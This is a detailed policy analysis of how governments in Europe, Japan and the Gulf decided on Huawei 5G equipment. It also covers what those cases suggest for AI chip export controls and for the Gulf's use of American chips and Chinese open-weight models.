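| Highest share of American arms | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Security ties made unrestricted use unlikely without making a ban likely. Even a country hosting the most American troops had only about a one-in-four chance of banning Huawei. Japan, Germany and South Korea, the three largest hosts, scored 4, 3 and 2. The alliance result is the weakest of the three statistically and is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce an association that strong up to one time in ten.

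Larger economies and bigger military spenders were more likely to reject Huawei. Christie and colleagues suggest that powerful states can better withstand Chinese retaliation. Price could also explain the pattern, because richer countries can more easily pay extra for Ericsson or Nokia. Tirkey had judged that China's nearness discouraged Asian governments from taking a hard line. Countries closer to Beijing were indeed more accepting of Huawei, but with only 70 states in the sample, the difference could be due to chance.

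Neither trade with the United States nor exports to China had a detectable effect. Imports from China made states more accepting. The researchers describe this as a small factor, but their coefficient of −0.082 per percentage point is not especially small. A state whose share of imports from China was ten percentage points higher would have less than half the odds of landing in a more restrictive category.

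### Problems with the table and the scale

The main results table does not quite match the rest of the article. It lists five cut points, but a four-category outcome needs only three. Five would fit six categories, and Christie and colleagues ran a six-category version as a check, so they may have printed that one by mistake. They report a z-score (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.95 for American troops, but the table's figures give about 2.6. For Chinese imports, the table's standard error of 0.012 would make the result overwhelmingly significant, but the table marks it as significant at the 5 percent level and the text at the 10 percent level. A misprint is the most likely explanation. They found substantially the same results with four categories and six, so the direction of the findings is probably reliable, but the exact figures are less so.

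The test of trade was also weak. It covered only 52 states and included imports, exports and total trade in the same model, although total trade is the sum of the other two. This overlap makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one measure. American trade may therefore have had an effect that the model could not detect.

Three measures support patron-client theory, but its model fits less well overall than the model of power and distance. The table gives log-likelihoods of −111.4 for the patron-client model, which covers 68 states, and −106.7 for the power and distance model, which covers 70 (closer to zero is better). Christie and colleagues never combined the two sets of measures, so they cannot show whether American troops matter among countries of equal wealth.

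The scale mixes government decisions with commercial ones. About ten of the 23 states that scored 3 did so mainly because operators had picked other suppliers. New Zealand's government had said it would not ban Huawei, and Norway had no official restrictions, yet both scored the same as France, which had refused to let operators renew their Huawei licences after 2028. Poland scored 4, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia scored 3, although all three had signed security agreements with the United States that in effect shut Huawei out. At the accepting end, the scale partly measures how early a country built its network. Iraq was not yet considering 5G and scored 2, while rich countries that had moved quickly with Huawei scored 1.

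European Union membership may explain much of the pattern. By a count of the published scores, 17 of the 20 EU members in the sample scored 3 or 4, compared with 12 of the other 50 states. Most EU members also belong to NATO, so the alliance measure may partly reflect European policy. Finland and Sweden, two of the exceptions outside NATO at the time, are home to Nokia and Ericsson respectively. Even in the EU, a score of 3 could be far from a government restriction. In June 2023, EU commissioner Thierry Breton complained that only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

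The Gulf states are the clearest exception to patron-client theory. Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all scored 1, although they host American troops or give American forces access to bases. Timing may be part of the reason, since the appendix dates the first four countries' Huawei decisions to between October 2019 and March 2020, before Washington launched the Clean Network. The Emirates were under intense American pressure when coding ended. These governments may also have doubted that Washington would withdraw its protection over a telecoms contract, which would have weakened its leverage over them.

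### Evidence from 185 countries

Li (2024), in *Technology War Frontier*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, used a simpler yes-or-no outcome for 185 countries, counting a country as restrictive if it had joined the Clean Network or explicitly banned Huawei. About one in five had. Countries that received more American arms were more likely to restrict Huawei, while those that received more Chinese arms were less likely to. Li estimates that a country at the 75th percentile for American arms was about 19 percentage points more likely to restrict Huawei than a country that received none. Restrictions were also more likely in parliamentary systems, a domestic factor that Christie and colleagues did not test.

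The two studies' findings on arms are not fully independent. Li's data count joining an American programme as a restriction, and the 70-state study gives a higher score to states that signed a security agreement with Washington. Both studies therefore partly use closeness to the United States to predict closeness to the United States. Li's arms data also run to 2023, after many states had made their decisions, so some deliveries could have been a reward for restricting Huawei.

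The two studies appear to disagree about trade. Li found that countries with more predicted trade with China restricted Huawei more, and attributed this to protectionism and fear of dependence. For this test, Li did not use actual trade but estimated it with a gravity model from a country's economic size, its distance from China and its continent. The result may therefore reflect the fact that large economies and European economies restricted Huawei more often, which would agree with Christie and colleagues.

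Neither study measured how much Huawei equipment a country already had. Tirkey considered this important in Africa, Russia and Central Asia, along with Chinese investment and the lack of a clear American strategy. Michael Goodier, who mapped countries' positions for NS Tech from news reports and official statements, likewise found South America, Africa and parts of Central Asia more sympathetic to Huawei. Many of these countries are also poorer and have weaker security ties to Washington, so the available data cannot separate the effects of existing equipment, income and security ties.

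### Changes since 2021

Christie and colleagues noted two changes, both in NATO countries, soon after they finished coding. Turkey moved from 2 to 1 in March 2022, when Türk Telekom signed a 5G memorandum with Huawei. Canada moved from 3 to 4 two months later, when it banned Huawei.

Vietnam has since moved towards China. It scored 3 because its operators avoided Huawei and one Vietnamese company had announced its own 5G network. *Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after US tariffs* (The Star, 2025) reports that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, won several contracts there in 2025. Relations with Beijing had warmed, and American tariffs had soured relations with Washington. A group that included Huawei won a $23 million contract in April, weeks after the White House introduced the tariffs, and ZTE won antenna contracts worth more than $20 million, according to UnHerd. The sums are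 modest, and Ericsson and Nokia supply the core of the network. But in March 2026 Guarascio and Nguyen reported that a third operator, Mobifone, was also talking to Chinese suppliers. On the 2021 scale Vietnam would now probably score 2. The timing suggests that trade with the United States can matter after all, at least when Washington disrupts it. But one country's case is not enough to separate the effect of the tariffs from that of warmer ties with Beijing.

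Portugal, Germany and Spain all scored 3 in 2021 but have since taken different approaches to Huawei. Portugal got that score because its operators had decided against the company. Since 2023 the government has restricted high-risk suppliers itself, and it has now extended those rules (Telecompaper, *Portugal renews 5G network security restrictions*). In October 2026 Germany was moving towards expelling Huawei, while Spain had decided to keep it in mobile networks (El Español, *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei*, 2026). Germany's network regulator is considering whether to class 5G base stations, which connect phones to the network, as especially sensitive components (Semlali, *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, 2026). Germany and Spain are both in NATO, so alliance membership alone cannot explain why their policies differ.

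Austria, which scored 2, still has Chinese equipment in its networks. Two of its three main operators told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that they opposed a blanket exclusion (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026). One of them, Drei, said a large-scale replacement would affect several thousand mobile sites and cost several hundred million euros. An operator facing such costs can support stricter security rules and still oppose a ban.

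The European Commission proposed in January 2026 to give operators 36 months to phase out high-risk suppliers. Member governments want a more flexible deadline that takes account of the security risk, the state of each network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*, reports that GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, estimates that removing Chinese equipment would cost up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure. Operators would pay much of this cost, so they have an interest in a high estimate. A strict version of the law would also apply to Austria, Ireland and Hungary, the three EU members in the study that scored below 3, whatever their security ties to Washington.

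## How Japan, Britain and Germany decided on Huawei

On the 2021 scale of attitudes to Huawei, Japan and Britain scored 4, a full ban, and Germany scored 3. All three are American allies that trade heavily with China, so their alliances alone cannot explain why Japan excluded the company quietly, Britain did so publicly and Germany kept postponing a decision. In *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, Krolikowski and Hall (2023) studied the three governments using official documents, news reports and off-the-record conversations. They argue that all three made "non-decision decisions", meaning that none made a single, explicit and final choice to exclude Huawei. Japan did not announce its choice, Britain attributed its choice to an American rule, and Germany split the question into a series of smaller ones.

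Early on, each government ruled Huawei out of the core of the network, the central systems that identify users and route their traffic. The dispute was about the radio access network, the base stations and their antennas. This is by far the largest part of a mobile network, and operators in all three countries already used Huawei equipment in their 4G radio networks. No domestic company in any of the three could replace Huawei one for one in the short term. Washington still insisted that only a complete ban would make the networks safe.

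After Australia announced an open ban in 2018, Beijing publicly denounced it and Chinese purchases of Australian goods fell. Krolikowski and Hall suggest that this experience may have influenced the Japanese, British and German governments. But they chose their three cases to develop a concept, and all three governments moved towards excluding Huawei. Their study therefore cannot show how often avoiding an open ban protects a country from such a response.

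### Japan: a ban without an announcement

Japanese officials had reason to fear economic retaliation from China. Chinese consumers had boycotted Japanese goods in earlier disputes, and China had apparently restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, during a territorial dispute. Officials also wanted to protect intelligence cooperation with the United States. The prime minister's office took charge and treated Huawei as a security matter from the start, and there was much less public argument than there later was in Britain and Germany.

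Japan took its main steps within a week. On 7 December 2018 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the government might bar Huawei and ZTE from public contracts. On 10 December officials from several ministries agreed to consider security risks as well as price in government purchases. They named no company, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the aim was not to exclude any particular firm. The big mobile operators then said they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks, although nobody had publicly asked them to.

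On 14 December, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications added a last-minute clause to its criteria for allocating 5G frequencies. Applicants had to "pay attention to" government policy, including the new purchasing rules, and guard against supply-chain risks. The wording was mild, but the ministry decides which operators get frequencies, and operators can't run a 5G business without them. British and German operators bid for theirs at auction, so their governments lacked this influence.

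SoftBank bore most of the cost. It was the only major Japanese operator with Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations, and it was about to list its mobile business on the stock exchange. Worries about the cost of replacing the equipment hurt the share price. Two Japanese manufacturers, NEC and Fujitsu, benefited. The telecoms group NTT bought 5 percent of NEC to help it develop 5G technology, and Fujitsu worked with Ericsson. The government added a 15 percent tax cut for companies investing in 5G. In October 2019 Abe was still telling parliament that the policy targeted no company or country and did not result from an American demand.

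Beijing reacted little to Japan's decision. Krolikowski and Hall attribute this to the lack of an announcement, which left China with no obvious target. That may be only part of the reason, because Huawei also had less to lose in Japan than in Germany, with only one major operator's base stations at stake.

### Britain: from a cap to a ban

Huawei was well established in Britain before ministers paid it much attention. By 2007 BT, the country's largest telecoms group, was using Huawei equipment across its network after only a minimal official review. In 2008 the domestic intelligence agency MI5 warned that China could exploit weaknesses in the equipment to get into BT's network.

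Britain responded by inspecting Huawei's products. In 2010 Huawei set up an evaluation centre, known as the Cell, where Huawei employees examined the company's equipment and advised operators on the risks. From 2014 an oversight board reviewed the centre's work every year. A British cyber-security official chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. In 2018 the board reported shortcomings in Huawei's engineering and said it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. Critics noted that Huawei had still not fixed the problems a year later.

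British operators remained confident in Huawei and told ministers that a ban would delay 5G by up to a year. In spring 2019 a leak from the National Security Council, where senior ministers discuss security, revealed that the government planned to let Huawei supply antennas and other parts outside the network's core, against the wishes of the intelligence community. Britain had more to lose than Japan or Germany from Pompeo's threat to limit intelligence sharing, because it belongs to the Five Eyes, a partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Chinese ambassador hinted that Chinese investment might suffer if Britain excluded Huawei. With Brexit under way, Britain hoped to expand trade with both the United States and China.

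In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government partially banned Huawei. On the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), it kept "high-risk vendors" out of the network's core and capped their share of the rest at 35 percent. Operators said they would comply. Pompeo urged Johnson to ban Huawei completely, and President Trump reportedly did the same by telephone, without success.

Johnson found it harder to resist pressure from his own party. Thirty-eight Conservative members of parliament backed an amendment to exclude Huawei from 5G by 2023. They lost the vote, but China's handling of the coronavirus pandemic and its plans for a security law in Hong Kong brought them more support. By May the rebels and their supporters numbered 50, enough to defeat the government.

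#### The May 2020 chip rule

The United States had restricted American sales to Huawei since May 2019, but Huawei designed many of its own chips and relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this route by amending the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American equipment, so it now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed.

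The American rule affected Britain because its security advice was based on years of studying Huawei's products. If Huawei had to switch to other chips, the NCSC would have to assess unfamiliar designs from a company whose engineering it already distrusted. In July 2020 the NCSC concluded that the rule made Huawei's equipment less secure and harder to verify. The government banned new installations of Huawei 5G equipment from 2021 and required operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Parliament provided the legal basis with the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021.

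The timing suggests that the rule cutting off Huawei's chips may have achieved what persuasion had not. Johnson had resisted direct appeals from Pompeo and Trump, but he reversed his policy within about two months of the rule. The NCSC, which had recommended the cap, also changed its advice for a reason that did not exist in January.

But by May the government could no longer count on winning a vote in Parliament. According to leaked minutes, Eddie Lister, Johnson's chief of staff, told a Huawei lobbyist in 2020, "We are caught". He said the Americans were concerned, and so were members of Parliament, who objected to China over Covid, Hong Kong and human rights. The American rule let ministers change course without admitting that Trump or their own rebels had forced them to. It also let them tell Beijing that the decision was due to circumstances outside their control.

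A comparison with other countries also weakens the claim. The rule restricted Huawei's chips for every customer, but in October 2021 a majority of the 70 states on the Huawei scale were still using the company or open to it. Germany kept building with Huawei equipment. Most plausibly, the rule determined when Britain acted and on what grounds, but the revolt in Parliament would probably have forced a tighter limit anyway.

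### Germany: eight years of partial steps

German operators depended more heavily on Chinese equipment. It made up 65 percent of Deutsche Telekom's 4G network, 55 percent of Vodafone's and 50 percent of Telefónica's, according to figures Krolikowski and Hall take from the consultancy Strand Consult. When the question became public in late 2018, all three also had 5G partnerships with Huawei.

In February 2019 Chancellor Angela Merkel's cabinet decided not to exclude Huawei and to have the Federal Office for Information Security inspect and certify components. Huawei had already opened a laboratory in Bonn where the agency's staff could examine its equipment and source code. A security catalogue that October set out the certification process and asked suppliers to declare in writing that they were trustworthy. Critics in several parties, including Merkel's own, thought this far too weak.

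The German government was divided. Merkel, the economy and interior ministers and the head of the information-security office were willing to let Huawei take part. The foreign ministry, the foreign intelligence service, the Social Democrats (Merkel's coalition partners), the opposition parties and some prominent Christian Democrats wanted to keep it out. Audi and Mercedes sold about a third of their cars in China, and the Chinese ambassador threatened consequences if Germany excluded Huawei. German officials also took seriously the American threat to limit intelligence sharing, but many Germans found the American ambassador heavy-handed, and past American spying on German officials made the warnings sound hypocritical.

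Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom lobbied against a ban. Both agreed to remove Huawei from their core networks but planned to keep it in their radio networks. In documents leaked in June 2020, Deutsche Telekom managers described a full ban as "Armageddon" and estimated that replacing Huawei's equipment would take five years and cost €3 billion.

In April 2021, the German parliament passed the IT Security Law 2.0, which again avoided naming Huawei. Operators had to notify the interior ministry before using critical components. The ministry could then consider whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer and whether the purchase fitted the security goals of Germany, the EU and NATO. Merkel and her economy minister had tried to keep this political test out of the law, but parliament overruled them.

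Krolikowski and Hall expected the law to reduce Huawei's role over the following decade, but noted that enforcement would take time and that components classed as non-critical would be exempt from the test. At first the law changed very little. CEIAS's *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe’s 5G Infrastructure* (2023) puts the Chinese share of Germany's 5G radio network at 59 percent, one point above the 4G share in 2020. German operators took a vague instruction as permission to carry on, whereas Japanese operators had taken one as a warning. The difference makes sense because the German state had no frequencies to withhold and German operators had far more equipment to lose.

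#### The later deadlines

In July 2024, Germany's interior ministry finally reached an agreement with the three operators to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026 and replace critical functions in the systems that manage the rest of the network by the end of 2029. The agreement largely did not affect the antennas.

Pressure to close this gap grew in 2026. In June a fault in the railway's radio system stopped all Deutsche Bahn trains, and security politicians called for Chinese components to be excluded from critical infrastructure, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Forderungen nach Verbot chinesischer Teile in kritischer Infrastruktur* (2026). The network regulator plans to class base stations as critical, which would allow the interior ministry to prohibit particular manufacturers there too. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), drawing on Handelsblatt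 and Golem, reports that the regulator considers base stations critical because they perform central control functions and a failure could spread beyond one region.

All the network operators told the regulator that the classification would be disproportionate, and Deutsche Telekom warned of worse service. By early November the regulator had not said when it would finish the catalogue, and nobody knew how long operators would have to replace the equipment. The interior ministry is also preparing a ban on Chinese network technology, according to a Handelsblatt report summarised by Telecompaper. Germany has a firm deadline for the core, but eight years after the debate began it still has none for the base stations.

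### The European Union avoids naming China

The EU took a similar approach. Its first assessment of 5G risks, in October 2019, warned about suppliers from "hostile" countries without explicitly naming China, as ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019) noted. The 5G Security Toolbox, a set of recommended measures, followed in 2020, but member states could decide whether to use its powers against high-risk suppliers, and most had not done so by mid-2023.

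On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make restrictions mandatory in a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). Under the first draft, the Commission could designate a country as a cyber-security concern and then restrict components from suppliers based there or controlled by its companies or citizens. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that control could be indirect, through a chain of companies, and that having executive management in the country would be enough. The 36-month removal period for mobile networks would begin once the Commission listed a supplier as high-risk.

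China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, filed formal objections on 17 April, calling the draft's "non-technical risk" subjective and arbitrary. In September, 17 telecoms executives, including the heads of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, published an open letter against the plan. *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Deutsche Telekom also urged Berlin to resist it. The companies' interests overlapped with Beijing's, but they objected mainly to the cost.

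At the end of November, EU member governments dropped the plan to designate countries, reportedly because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that regulators would instead assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name high-risk adversaries would weaken the EU's influence.

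Huawei could still lose its place in European networks. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026) points out that the draft act would stop operators from depending on high-risk suppliers for critical equipment. But without a country designation, regulators would have to make a case against each company instead of covering a whole group of suppliers at once. Governments have yet to settle the removal deadline.

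### Costs and progress

Most estimates of the cost of removing Chinese equipment come from the companies that would have to pay, and they cover different things.

| Estimate | Source | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | Vodafone, 2020 | Its core network |
| €3 billion over five years | Deutsche Telekom, leaked in 2020 | Existing Huawei equipment in its network |
| Up to £2 billion, with a delay of two to three years | British government, July 2020 | The effect of the January and July decisions on 5G |
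| Up to €40 billion | Telecoms executives' letter, 2026 | Equipment replacement across Europe under CSA2 |

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman gave a much higher estimate than the operators, saying that CSA2 could cost the EU more than €360 billion over five years, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026). His figure may be higher partly because the act would cover 18 critical sectors, but Beijing, like the operators, benefits from a high estimate. Such estimates also depend on the deadline, because an operator given three years to replace its equipment must scrap more of it before it wears out than one given seven.

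A ban does not remove equipment quickly. In its 2023 review, three years after Britain's ban, CEIAS found the Chinese share of the country's radio network stable at above 40 percent. CEIAS also lists nine European countries with no Chinese equipment in their 5G radio networks, including Sweden, Denmark, the Czech Republic and Latvia.

Public opinion does not explain these differences. In a CEIAS survey from late 2020, only 20.8 percent of British respondents supported 5G cooperation with Chinese companies, compared with 44.8 percent in Latvia, which has no Chinese equipment in its 5G radio network. Germans were about as sceptical as the European average, yet Germany kept one of the highest shares of Chinese equipment.

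### What carries over to AI

The lessons for AI here are inferences from the 5G cases. Data centres and cloud services are the parts of AI most like radio networks, and a government that waits to restrict a supplier of them will face a larger bill and stronger lobbying against the restriction. Models are easier to replace, although a clinic that switched would have to check the new model's answers.

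The firms with most to lose from a government's decision will also supply much of the evidence. In AI, these would be cloud operators and companies that have adapted a particular model to their work. A government can rely on them less by estimating the costs itself before it sets a deadline. It can also use powers it already has, as Japan's ministry did when it allocated radio frequencies. For AI, a government can use public contracts and, for data centres, building permits and electricity connections. None of these would stop a private company from downloading a model.

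Vague rules have a mixed record. Japan's worked because operators knew what the ministry wanted and could not risk ignoring it. Germany's left operators free to keep buying for years, which made the later restrictions more expensive. In AI, a test of who controls a supplier makes sense for a cloud service, because the supplier goes on running it. The test is less suited to a downloaded model. CEIAS stresses that buyers of 5G equipment continue to depend on vendors for maintenance, whereas a model can run for years without its developer. A health regulator would learn more by testing the model itself, though the results may not reassure it. In Britain, after eight years of inspections at the Cell, the officials overseeing it were less confident in Huawei than before. Those inspectors could read source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

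The May 2020 rule shows how a country that controls an upstream part of a supply chain can change a product's value to buyers everywhere without asking them. American control over chipmaking could do the same to Chinese AI by limiting the chips available to train new models or run Chinese cloud services abroad. Such limits would not affect models that buyers had already downloaded, just as Huawei's installed base stations kept working.

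## The Gulf: American chips and Chinese models

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both scored 1 on the 2021 Huawei scale, meaning full use of the company's equipment, although both have close military ties to the United States. They have had less freedom in choosing AI chips, because Washington lets American companies sell advanced chips to the Gulf only on conditions meant to keep the technology from China. The Emirates accepted far-reaching conditions and in July 2026 got easier access to chips than their neighbours have. Saudi Arabia buys the same kind of chip under licence, and in September 2026 it presented an Arabic model that a Chinese company had developed for it.

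### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI group founded in 2018 with businesses in energy, health care and mapping. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls it. G42 had partnerships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI Genomics and had invested in other Chinese firms, according to the Middle East Institute, a research institute in Washington. Some American officials worried about the security of data that passed through the group.

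The New York Times described G42's ties to China in November 2023. Within weeks, G42 announced that it would cut off its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) treated the remark as a choice of the American camp. In early 2024, G42's investment fund said it had also sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

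Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, after what it called close consultation with both governments. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, welcomed the deal because it pushed out Huawei. The Biden administration later approved chip exports for a Microsoft facility in the Emirates. GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* describes extensive limits on who could use the site, including a bar on China and its officials. G42 had changed its suppliers, but Washington still preferred to send the chips to an American company that would run them in the Emirates.

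### Capital, energy and location

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled a much larger project in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it.

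The Emirates had energy, a useful location and capital to offer. Its energy would come from nuclear, solar and gas plants, at a time when data centres had become politically contentious in the United States. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country, close enough for American cloud companies to serve them from there without long delays. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

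Washington also wanted control over the customers. The two governments promised to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, in which a cloud provider verifies who is renting its machines. They reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. An Emirati university or start-up would therefore normally get its computing through one of those providers, even though the campus is in the UAE.

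A preliminary agreement in 2025 would have let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of chips, but they arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. That October the United States approved exports only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the Emirates agreed to reciprocal investment. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42's own licences were still held up in negotiations with the Commerce Department.

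G42 got its first large approval in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised it and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Peng Xiao promised that G42 would continue to match in the United States what it built at home. The order of events suggests that Emirati money influenced the decision, but G42 was offering stronger security measures in the same months, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

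### The licence terms and who checks them

The November approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not list. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, said it would monitor compliance. G42 said it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance rules that it had developed and American authorities had approved.

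Self-policing would not have satisfied officials who distrusted G42. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's head of economic affairs, described a system meant to let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using the company's clusters to break export rules. Few buyers of American hardware have let the seller's government look so closely at how they use it. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, according to The Next Web.

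A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 replaced individual licences with a list of approved recipients. An exporter can ship Nvidia servers without a licence if the final recipient and every end user in the Emirates are on the list. Otherwise, it must apply for one. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who qualifies.

| Recipient in the Emirates | Advanced chips without a licence? | Limits |
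|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | To stay approved after that, they must become American companies or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
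| Other companies | No | Can request approval, with a decision due within 30 days |

Approval does not lift the separate controls on dangerous end uses and restricted customers. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities to watch for smuggling networks.

The July rule's most unusual condition is that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" to keep their easier access to chips automatically. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, selling shares to Americans or both. Either change would give Washington more legal power over G42 than an inspection system could, but it would also weaken the Emirates' claim to own a national AI champion.

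Some of the promises each side has made are easier to check than others. American officials can count delivered chips, inspect sites and review records of who used a cluster, but they have more trouble confirming that a company has given up its old contacts. When a Democratic member of Congress asked about G42's former links with China, Helberg replied that "to the best of his knowledge" they had ended and that the government had done thorough due diligence, according to a report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Emirates can see whether chips arrive and can slow its American investments if they do not, but it has no comparable way to make sure that a later administration keeps the rule.

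### A campus in a war zone

The Emirates' location became a liability in 2026. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the campus's first 1-gigawatt cluster, as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops.

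Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates was redesigning it. The new plan would probably spread data centres across the country instead of building one campus, with some underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. Planners were adding air defences, including interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Hosting American technology had always carried a commercial risk that Washington would change the terms. It now also carried a military risk, which a buyer could have avoided by renting the same computing from a data centre in Europe.

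By early December 2026, construction had finished on two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts, and the site was entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of the first cluster and 4 percent of the 5 gigawatts announced nineteen months earlier. That is quick for a project of this size in a country under attack for part of the year, but the Emirates still made its concessions on China well before it had most of the computing power it was promised.

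### Chinese technology that stayed in the Emirates

The Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China did not remove Chinese technology from the country's 5G networks, which mobile operators built with Huawei equipment. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets after Washington pressed it over Huawei's role in those networks. The July 2026 rule sets no condition on telephone networks.

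Existing equipment probably explains much of this difference. G42 already needed new machines for its AI work, so dropping Chinese suppliers mostly changed what it would buy next, whereas mobile operators would have had to replace working equipment. Washington also had more to withhold in AI, because no Chinese company can supply advanced chips in the volumes the Gulf wants, while Huawei's competitors for network contracts include the European companies Ericsson and Nokia.

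The choice of models is less clear-cut. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model for mathematics, science and code. Its developers built it by further training Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think is small, at 32 billion parameters, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

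K2 Think did not break G42's promise to stop using Chinese hardware. Whether it fits the wider undertaking to cut AI ties with China depends on what counts as a tie. Alibaba had already published the Qwen weights, so the university needed no contract or help from Alibaba, which got no access to Emirati machines. Someone who reads the undertaking strictly could still object that Emirati engineers were building on Chinese work and adding to its prestige. The Emirates has alternatives to Qwen, such as the Falcon models that another Abu Dhabi institute trains from scratch, but using Qwen saved time and money.

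### Saudi Arabia's Arabic model

Saudi Arabia has bargained through Humain, a company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centres. In September 2026 it planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and said the war had not delayed the work, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain's November 2025 approval covered as many Nvidia chips as G42's. The July 2026 rule gave Humain nothing further, and Saudi Arabia remains outside the favoured group that the Emirates joined. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states.

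On 3 September 2026, Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic-language model based on MiniMax-M3, which the Chinese company MiniMax had published with open weights in June. Humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters, according to Liu (2026), *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process each piece of text, so a large model costs less to run. The developers trained MiniMax-M3 further on more than a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of Arabic writing. Such training can teach a model grammar, idiom and local knowledge that its original data covered thinly.

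Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the arrangement gives the Saudi partner infrastructure it can control, upgrade and adapt. That is largely true of any open-weight model. A closed American model might have performed better, but it would not have given the partner that control.

The Saudi project involves a closer relationship with China than K2 Think did. Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026), so Humain had a Chinese contractor as well as a Chinese starting point. If MiniMax trained the model on its own machines, American chips in Saudi Arabia were not involved. If it used Humain's licensed Nvidia chips over a network, a Chinese company got the kind of access to American hardware that Washington's controls aim to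 prevent. For export controls, whose chips were used matters more than the nationality of the finished model.

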